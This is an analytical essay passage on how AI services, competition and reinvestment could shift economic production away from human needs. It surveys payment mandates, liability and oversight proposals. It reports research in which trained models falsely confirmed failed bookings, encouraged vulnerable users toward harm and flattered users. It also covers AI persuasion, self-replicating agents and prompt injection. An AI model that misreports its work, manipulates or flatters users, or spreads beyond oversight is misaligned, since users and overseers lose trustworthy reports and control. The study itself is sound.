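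Each firm starts with $100 million, earns 10% a year and uses the same AI services under the same human review. One retains 90% of its profit and the other retains 60%. A firm that earns a return *r* and retains a fraction *s* of it grows at the rate *rs*, so these firms grow by 9% and 6% a year. After *t* years, the ratio of their capital is

(1.09 / 1.06)ᵗ

After 50 years the first firm has about $7.4 billion and the second about $1.8 billion, so the first holds 80% of their combined capital.

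Now suppose both firms retain 90% of their profits, but one pays for human review and earns 9.5% instead of 10%. After 50 years, the firm without review holds 55% of the combined capital. In this example, the difference in reinvestment matters much more than the difference in autonomy. A law that limited every AI system to bounded tasks would leave the 80% unchanged.

The example overstates the power of reinvestment in a real market. A fast-growing firm eventually runs out of customers or good projects, and its return falls. The firm that pays dividends can raise money by selling new shares, and its shareholders may use their dividends to buy shares in other growing companies, which puts the money back into expansion. Human consumption ultimately depends on how much the owners spend, so retained profits have an effect of their own mainly when owners can't or don't make firms pay them out.

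### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases a much broader claim about competition on biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies use different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and successful designs get more copies and imitators.

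Hendrycks describes how competition could erode human control. In his example, a company's AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions for a year and needs no corrections. Managers stop checking its work, and later they replace the detailed instructions with requests for campaigns like the ones that succeeded. To carry out its plans, the AI gets access to a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to give AI this much control fall behind competitors that do. Competition weakens moral limits in a similar way. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to earn more.

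He points to the Price equation, which describes how the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each system leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half the AI services in a market work without human review. If these grow by 20% while the rest stay level, their share rises from 50% to 54.5%. If instead their errors drive customers away and they shrink by 20%, their share falls to 44.4%. Natural selection operates in both cases, so meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine whether autonomy becomes more or less common. That depends on factors such as liability and the value of speed.

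The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but think these conditions are very easy to meet. Natural evolution works through many small, blind changes passed from parent to offspring. AI developers, however, borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which dog breeders can select for gentleness and obedience. Fierce competition among AI companies could likewise produce docile systems if buyers want them. Boudry makes the case for general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), though he takes natural selection more seriously there as a source of selfish AI than Bostrom's argument about instrumental subgoals.

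Their aviation analogy fits their view well. Airlines compete hard on price, but flying has become much safer. Crashes are costly and impossible to hide, and regulators hold every airline to similar standards. These are several of the conditions that protect human review, and much AI work lacks them. In domestication, too, breeders select only for traits they can see and care about. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got them, but many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Hendrycks similarly notes that a system can spread by merely appearing useful. If customers can't tell a correct tax return from one that only looks correct, they may end up selecting for systems whose returns look correct.

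Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense. A translation program that followed every instruction could therefore count as selfish if it put a translator out of work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Markets will quite likely favour selfishness of this kind, but we can infer little from that about whether an AI would defy its owner.

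The critics' reassurance is also limited for an economy of services, because a service can fully obey its owner and still harm other people. If firms are the buyers, competition will favour services that suit firms, including firms that want to grow without limit.

Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination among companies and countries could stop the competition that drives selection. His critics accept that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that systems reproduced without human supervision and the ones best at surviving and eliminating rivals spread. An open-ended agent that earned its own money and rented computers to run more copies of itself would come close to this. Its copies would spread as long as they could pay their bills, even if no human wanted what they produced.

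## When AI services shape the demand they answer

Competition favours the AI services that customers keep paying for, and services can influence what customers want. Imagine a man who asks a cooking service for a cheap dinner he can make in half an hour. It gives him a lentil recipe and stops. Over the following year it also comments on his meals, recommends a better knife and mentions that many people his age worry about tinned food. By the end of the year he buys three times as much through the service as he did at the start, and he placed every order himself. If the service taught him to enjoy cooking, it did him good. But it could have produced the same sales by making him afraid of food he used to like, in which case it failed him even though it answered all his requests.

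### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists argued about this problem long before AI. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a desire for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. We would applaud anyone who found him these goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up again, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith concluded that nobody can defend production by the wants it satisfies if it also creates those wants.

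Galbraith described two ways that production creates wants. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers advertise. A later edition of his book puts American advertising at about $110 billion in 1987, though not all of that money went into creating wants. He thought advertising worked only on people far removed from physical need, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he wants food. He formally concluded only that, in a rich society, we can no longer assume that more production brings more welfare.

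Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961, in an essay that Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025) reprints. He agreed that people learn most of their wants, and guessed that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that if learned wants were unimportant, literature would be too, since nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them and schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry. He also denied that any one producer can determine what people want. Producers compete without coordinating, each customer can choose among their offers, and other people's example influences her more than any seller does. Hayek conceded, however, that if a producer could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

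Hayek was right that a learned want can be as real as an innate one. His reassurance that producers cannot determine wants depends more on the markets of his time. A poster shows everyone the same message, and rivals can hang their own posters beside it. An AI service can talk to one person in private, remember which suggestions worked and choose which rival offers to show. It may therefore come closer to determining wants than any advertiser could in 1961. But that person can also get a second AI service's opinion in a few seconds, so comparing offers may also be easier than it was then.

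The two essays suggest testing whether a want survives, regardless of where it came from. Researchers could give the cooking service to a random half of a group of volunteers. After some months, they would tell the users how the service had influenced them, which of its claims were false and who profited. The users would then go without it for a month and choose again, with rival offers available. If they still want what the service taught them to want, their demand is a fair guide to their interests. A student who hears that her teacher set out to make her like Jane Austen will probably keep reading Austen, but the man who gave up tinned food will probably go back to it once he hears that the service invented the danger.

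The test can be wrong. A month may be too short for someone with an addiction, and a person whose values have changed completely may approve of the change for that reason. It therefore helps to know whether the company gained from changing people's wants, as well as from satisfying them.

### How a firm can select for influence without intending it

Suppose the cooking company tries two versions of its service on separate groups of new users and records the monthly revenue per user in dollars:

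| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Version B | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 62 |

Version A sells people what they already want. Version B earns less in the first month because it spends much of each conversation on expensive ingredients that few users buy yet, but from the second month on, users want those ingredients. Each version has earned a total of 20 after two months, and B leads from then on. The company will end up with A if it trains its service on one month's revenue from new users, and with B if it keeps whichever version earned more over five months. Nobody at the company has to plan this. The developers may have thought they were testing a chattier style, and every conversation still ends when the user has his recipe.

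Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this effect in learning algorithms. A program that recommends news can get better at predicting clicks by modelling its readers more accurately, or by changing them until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change readers hidden when it exists but does not affect the program's behaviour. A different training method can reveal the incentive, even with the same measure of success.

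Their simplest test of this kind is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point, so the program faces the same choice as the cooking company. The researchers rewarded each program only for its current move and wanted it to ignore the future. Ordinary learning programs nearly always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

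Judging systems over shorter periods may not be a sufficient precaution. Some cooperation appeared even when the researchers selected programs after every move. They suggest that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already benefiting when they measure it. The cooking company would have the same problem if it compared revenue in the fourth month alone, when B earns 14 and A earns 10.

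Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the programs between environments, so that none of them benefits from its own earlier influence. The cooking company could make its versions exchange users every month. After two months, A would have earned 10 from its first group and perhaps 14 from the group that B had changed. B would have earned only 6 from each. In the simple tests, this method removed most of the unwanted behaviour. It did not work well on a simulated news site, where selection among 20 recommendation programs produced more accurate predictions but also larger and faster changes in readers' interests. The simulation assumed that readers become more interested in any topic the site puts at the top. It therefore shows that selection can exploit changeable readers, but not how changeable real readers are.

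Giving an AI system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are would also cause problems. Krueger and colleagues note that people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. They would rather remove a system's incentive to change preferences than reward it for preventing change. A cooking service with no incentive to change its users' tastes might still introduce someone to anchovies.

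### Advice worth following and advice that people follow

Drexler deals with a similar problem in section 25 of his report, on AI systems that give advice. Let *V* be the value of a piece of advice if the client follows it, and *q* the chance that she does. An adviser optimised for the results it brings about maximises

*q* × *V*

while an adviser optimised for results on the condition that the client follows the advice maximises *V* alone.

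Suppose closing a loss-making branch would save a shop owner $100,000, but she is only 40% likely to agree. Shortening its opening hours would save $60,000, and she is 80% likely to agree. An adviser that maximises *V*, the saving if she agrees, recommends closing the branch. One that maximises *q* × *V*, where *q* is the probability that she agrees, recommends shorter hours, which save an average of $48,000 compared with $40,000 for closing. But it could raise its score further by exaggerating the branch's losses until she is 90% likely to close it, for an average saving of $90,000. The adviser that maximises *V* can't raise its score by exaggerating, because its score doesn't depend on her decision. Drexler therefore recommends the conditional version, which maximises *V*.

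This protects the owner's choice, but it depends on how the developer measures *V*. If *V* is how satisfied she says she is a year later, a system could raise its score by changing what satisfies her. It might then manipulate her later judgement of the decision, even if it didn't manipulate the decision itself.

Drexler admits that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' output, the most popular advice may be the most seductive rather than the most valuable. He thinks competition already favours systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and he expects this to continue unless something counteracts it. In Section 14.7 of his report, he gives examples of companies using the AI of the time to make games more addictive, keep people in comfortable filter bubbles and tune messages for appeal regardless of truth. He compares such services to foods that stimulate appetite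 regardless of health, and thinks limiting the harm raises questions of values and policy that may be intractable.

These services can meet Drexler's definition of a bounded service. A round of an addictive game ends after ten minutes and uses a fixed amount of computing, even if it leaves the player wanting another round.

### Training on users' approval

AI companies can easily collect feedback by letting users mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on such feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other models play the users. In each round, the Llama model held conversations, received positive or negative feedback, and learned from it.

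In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted this, so it learned to report a successful booking or to discourage people from travelling. In another setting, users treated the model as a therapist and discussed a harmful temptation such as drug use. They rated it highly when it encouraged them to give in, and it learned to do so within a few rounds.

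Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. At a company with a billion users, 2% would be 20 million people. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language found no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable user.

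The researchers had trouble correcting the behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

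These results come from simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. Unlike version B in the cooking example, the model exploited users' immediate approval rather than investing in what they would want later. Most of the training optimized only one or two turns ahead, and exploratory runs of up to ten turns produced no clear increase in harm, perhaps because the training was unstable. Judging a system over a short period would have removed version B's advantage with new users, but it would not have prevented this model from exploiting immediate approval.

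A milder case occurred in a real product, ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

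Later research suggests why those early users gave no warning. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that selected its models by ratings or repeat visits would therefore tend to select for flattery.

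In a study released in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Duvenaud, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users appeared to send messages to partners or relatives exactly as Claude had written them. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. The transcripts don't show how the users' lives went afterwards, and some of them may have been right to be pleased. But the ratings are another reason to doubt that approval is a good substitute for a person's interests.

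### How long persuasion lasts

A service that is good at persuasion could change wants more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a British participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The results compare each group with a chat about an unrelated subject:

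| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Still, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

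The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The cooking customer would therefore probably not notice that a danger was invented, so the test has to include telling him.

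In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading doesn't show that the arguments were bad, since people forget good arguments too. But the experiments measured mostly temporary changes in what people said or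 gave, rather than lasting changes in what they wanted.

The difference matters for version B, which profits only if the change in its users lasts. Suppose its extra revenue of 4 in the second month shrank to 15% of its previous size every month after that. B would earn 6 + 14 + 10.6 + 10.1 + 10.0, or about 50.7 in total, hardly more than A's 50, so one conversation would be a poor investment. But people talk to some AI services every day, and a service could renew the effect before it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues also think real influence may depend on how often people talk to AI. Their results don't establish whether repeated conversations produce a lasting change, or whether people learn to discount what they hear.

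The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger. Most people would close an advertisement that took 14 minutes. A service that someone already uses for recipes or work can get their attention more easily.

### When an AI service does the buying

A person may also let an AI service choose for her. The service's choice then counts as her demand in the market, whether or not her wants have changed. Bansal and colleagues found that AI buyers strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. In another 2025 experiment, Amine Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the order, prices, ratings and labels of the products. The AI agents' choices depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page, and the favoured positions varied by model. The agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to favour those the shop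 endorsed. Sellers could sometimes gain a lot of sales by having an AI make small changes to a product's description.

Biases like these can redirect production. Suppose half of all buyers choose for themselves and split evenly between two equally good toasters, while the other half use the same AI model, which picks the toaster at the top left of the page 70% of the time. That toaster gets 60% of sales, and its maker may build a larger factory to meet a preference that no person has. If a model update moves the bias to another part of the page, demand shifts with it.

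Such a bias may be an accident of training, but a payment from a seller gives an agent's owner a reason to create one. Suppose a kettle costs $40 and is worth $60 to the buyer, so she gains $20. Another costs $50 and is worth $62 to her, a gain of $12, but its maker pays the agent's owner a $5 commission. If the agent picks the second kettle, she loses $8 and the owner gains $5. A spending limit of $50 or more wouldn't prevent this. She would be better off paying anything less than $8 for an agent that took no commissions, so honest agents could in principle win her business. But she may not notice the loss, because the second kettle works well and she may never find out about the first.

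Who pays for a service depends partly on who can afford it. Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what the answers recommend. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free.

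A label shows users who is paying, which is some of the information the test calls for. Keeping advertisements apart from answers also removes the most direct reason to distort a recommendation. But neither measure governs how a company chooses between versions of its model. If one version leaves people slightly more dissatisfied with their kitchens, they may click on more kitchen advertisements, even if every answer is accurate and mentions no product. A company that selected versions by advertising revenue would then favour that one. Subscriptions weaken this incentive, but the company still has a reason to flatter users, because subscribers who enjoy the conversation are more likely to renew.

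Most sellers gain when people buy more, so influence of this kind would tend to raise human consumption. The consumption share could then look healthy even though people were buying things that did them little good. Services that manage savings can have the opposite incentive. Suppose a retired woman has $400,000 earning 5% a year after fees, and an AI adviser charges 0.5% of the balance each year. If she spends the $20,000 her savings earn each year, the balance stays level and the adviser's owner collects $40,000 over twenty years. If the adviser makes her anxious enough to spend only $10,000 a year, her savings grow to about $731,000 over the same period and the fees come to about $53,000. She would approve every decision herself, but half of what her savings earned in the first year would be reinvested instead of spent on her own life.

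## How contracts, payment systems and laws could keep services bounded

The retired woman's adviser earns more when she spends less, but she could remove that incentive by paying a flat fee. She could also make the adviser's authority expire every December unless she renews it. Such contracts are cheap and work well when the person who sets the limits wants to keep them, but they are less reliable for a firm that would profit from loosening them.

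### Limits in the instruction

A firm, or a law that binds firms, could attach four limits to every standing instruction:

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Main cost | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The bank or seller that receives the order | Work stops if nobody renews in time | Setting a date decades away |
| Spending limit | The bank or card issuer | The service misses good purchases above the limit | Spreading payments over several accounts |
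| Renewal by a named person | Auditors | That person's time | Renewing without reading |
| No power to delegate | Sellers that refuse orders from unlisted agents | The service can't hire specialists | Buying a finished result from a firm whose own agents do the work |

Expiry dates can make it much less likely that an instruction is out of date. With no expiry date, the copy shop owner's instruction had an 84% chance of being out of date after five years. If it expired every three months and she reconsidered it each time, that chance would be 9% when it next came up for renewal.

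Renewal takes a lot of work in a large firm. Suppose a company has 2,000 standing instructions, and a manager spends ten minutes reviewing each one every quarter. That takes 1,333 hours a year, or about two thirds of a full-time job. A large company can easily afford this, but the manager may start to approve each instruction in ten seconds, as many of the code reviewers did. The company could limit how many instructions one person may renew in a day, but only if it wanted careful renewals.

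The ban on delegation protects the spending limit. If a service with a $1,500 limit can hire three others and give each of them $1,500, the three can spend $4,500 in total without any service exceeding its limit. A milder rule would let the service hire others as long as they all drew on the same $1,500.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a shared set of rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. The latest version, 0.2, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. It added support for payments that an agent makes while its user is absent, such as for concert tickets the moment they go on sale. At the same time, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

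AP2 is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using them.

Suppose the copy shop owner wants to make a single purchase of 50 boxes of paper. Her agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of the goods and the price. She sees the basket on a screen that no language model controls and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. Both signed mandates contain a code computed from that basket, so nobody can attach her approval to a different one. The supplier and the company that provides her payment details check the mandates before the sale goes through.

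Now suppose she wants the agent to buy paper while she is away. She signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket, such as two suppliers, one kind of paper and a maximum price. They also identify the agent's digital key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses that key to sign a "closed" mandate for the basket and presents it with her open ones. The supplier checks the goods against her conditions, and the payment provider checks the amount and the recipient. If either can't confirm that the purchase meets her conditions, it can refuse and ask for her direct approval.

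| | Approval of one purchase | Signed standing authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner sees | The finished basket and its price | Conditions for future baskets |
| Who approves the final basket | The owner | The agent |
| What the supplier checks | That she approved this basket | That this basket meets her conditions |
| When the authority ends | After this purchase | At the expiry date, if there is one, or when its permitted uses run out |

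In a sample transaction from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorizes an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers for up to $200. The authorization expires after an hour, and the agent pays $199. This request is tightly bounded, but the same format allows payments that recur daily, monthly, yearly or "on demand", and the user can leave out both the cap on the number of payments and the total budget. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task but doesn't require any expiry. A user could therefore authorize an agent to make payments at any time, with no end date or limit on the total.

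AP2's most useful feature for bounded services is that its limits hold even if the agent disobeys. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent reads. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and leave all the checking to ordinary software with fixed rules. A manipulated agent might still choose bad paper, but it couldn't spend $10,000 if it were authorized to spend only $1,500.

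This protection is weaker if one company performs several of the roles. The rules allow a single company to supply the agent, the approval screen and the payment details. In one version of the scheme, suppliers also rely on the agent's provider to obtain the user's consent. The current specification doesn't cover agents that pass their authority to other agents, so it doesn't solve the delegation problem.

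Budgets are also difficult to enforce because somebody has to track what the agent has already spent. If an agent can use cards from two banks and each bank counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $2,000 on a $1,000 budget. EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for this problem and invited comments until 30 September 2026. It would create shared records that sellers and card issuers could use to check what a consumer had authorised, including recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. The framework was still in development in early October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

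The companies that write these rules have mixed incentives. The FIDO Alliance has a payments group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, and a group on delegation to agents chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. All these companies want to prevent fraud, but most also earn more when people buy more. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, writes that payments are moving from events that users trigger to "continuous, policy-driven processes". Better mandates make standing instructions safer to give, and therefore probably more common.

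### Capable AI without open-ended agency

Payment limits restrict what an agent can buy. Two proposals from 2025 would instead have developers build powerful AI that isn't an open-ended agent.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't try to change it. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain a set of data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The probability of an outcome *y*, given a situation *x* and data *D*, is

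*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σₕ *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*) × *P*(*h* | *D*)

where *h* stands for each theory in turn. The system doesn't bet everything on its favourite theory. Suppose the theory it considers 90% likely gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a rival theory, 10% likely, gives it a 50% chance. The combined chance is about 5.1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the chance of harm is too high. A guardrail set at 1% would block this action, although the favourite theory alone would have allowed it.

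Developers would have to adopt this method voluntarily unless a regulator required guardrails on agents. They would pay for the extra computing, and an overcautious guardrail would block some useful actions. The most serious objection is that a company can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best serve a goal, as the packaging company does with its planning service.

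Before the proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested such guardrails on a small scale, in a simple game where a system repeatedly chose among options, some of which could cause an explosion. There were few enough theories of how the game worked for a computer to calculate their probabilities exactly. Questions about a real company involve far too many theories for that, so a system would have to approximate, and its estimates would be less dependable. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea further.

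Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed broader limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He interprets AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He would keep building systems that lack at least one of these qualities, such as a highly capable program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Governments would cap the computing that developers could use, at about 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Developers of systems that combined all three qualities would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. Adopting the proposal would mean giving up whatever useful work fully autonomous systems would have done.

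However, computing is a poor measure of autonomy. A short program can make a tool more autonomous by calling it repeatedly, with little extra training. Developers also learn to get more from the same computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model trained at the cap after four years would match one that had needed 64 times as much computing at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and developers in countries that refused could ignore it. Aguirre's liability rule is less vulnerable to these problems because it depends on what a system can do. His institute organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, but AI companies have continued to sell more autonomous products.

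Either proposal could help prevent the last steps of the production web, in which AI systems refuse to give resources back, but a company could still use excellent tools to expand without limit.

### Rules for markets of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. As a warning of what might spread from such an economy, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading is thought to have set off.

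One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. If the hotel's pricing agent and a travel company's booking agent drove prices to absurd levels, people at the exchange could stop the losses before they affected the hotel's wages. Regulators could also require agents to register, withdraw the credentials of those that broke the rules, and even make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones. These controls slow useful trade, and as Tomašev and colleagues say, a completely sealed market would be useless. Firms could also avoid the controls by letting their agents trade in dollars elsewhere. No single party controls permeability, so a hotel that kept its agents in the supervised market might lose guests to one that didn't.

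A barrier against financial crises wouldn't necessarily prevent decoupling. Agents could trade in their own currency for decades without a crisis, using more and more electricity and land while people got nothing from it. To keep production tied to people, regulators would need a barrier that let goods and services flow freely to people but limited the agents' purchases of land, power and materials. The currency exchange would be a natural place to set that limit, because agents would have to use it to buy anything outside their own market.

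Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each person's agent would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result would be fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. People could buy the auctioned resources whether or not they worked. But better agents could still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

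Regulators can't enforce any of this unless they know whose agent they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that ordinary markets depend on legal identity and registration. A credit rating agency, for example, couldn't function if businesses had no fixed identity. AI agents currently lack such a system. One possible remedy is to treat them somewhat like corporations, so that an agent could sue and be sued in its own name.

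*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar proposal for legal entities called "A-corps", which would have rights, duties and something to lose. Agents can split and form swarms, so a court may not be able to tell which of them to hold responsible. A-corps would give AI systems a reason to organise themselves into identifiable groups, without the state first having to work out which of them shared a goal.

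An A-corp could make harmful agents easier to sue, but it might also make decoupling more likely. An A-corp needs assets to pay damages, and if it can keep and reinvest them, people's share of the economy could shrink, as it does in Growiec and colleagues' model. A registry linking every agent to a human or corporate owner would provide much of the accountability without this risk, but would work poorly for agents whose owners couldn't be found.

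According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), an AI agent can't currently use a bank or make a binding contract unless a legal entity sponsors it, and even a shell company depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The paper treats this requirement as an obstacle and proposes building an economy for agents on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that work without banks. But the requirement is also a safeguard, because somebody always has the legal authority to close the account. If agents could pay without banks, regulators would have to rely more on the companies that sell them computing and electricity.

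### Liability and human oversight

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Decisions like this raise the share of the harm that a firm bears (*λ* in the model of human review). The EU is also increasing firms' liability. Its revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, cover software, so a person injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

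Liability makes firms spend money on insurance and legal advice, and it slows their releases. Firms can avoid much of this liability by running agents through companies with few assets. If a company with $50,000 runs an agent that does $5 million of damage, its victims recover at most 1% of their losses. Compulsory insurance would cover part of the shortfall and give insurers a reason to inspect the agents they insure.

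Liability also requires that someone was harmed. If a packaging company builds a cardboard machine that nobody needs, it doesn't injure anyone in particular, so nobody can sue. Courts can make firms pay for accidents, fraud and pollution, but not for consumption being a small share of the economy.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. National regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The EU has postponed the duties for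 uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

Oversight takes staff time, and a firm can formally comply with an overseer who approves everything. To prevent this, the law requires overseers to know that people tend to trust machines too readily, but a regulator can't easily observe whether overseers resist that tendency.

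Even excellent oversight covers decisions one at a time, so it can correct every unfair decision without affecting what the economy builds. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. An overseer might find that the system wrongly refused a nurse and reverse the decision, while the bank moves half its lending from mortgages to robot factories. The rules on creditworthiness protect individual people, so they don't cover a loan to a factory, and nobody asked the overseer how much the bank should lend to households.

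### Taxes, public ownership and transfers

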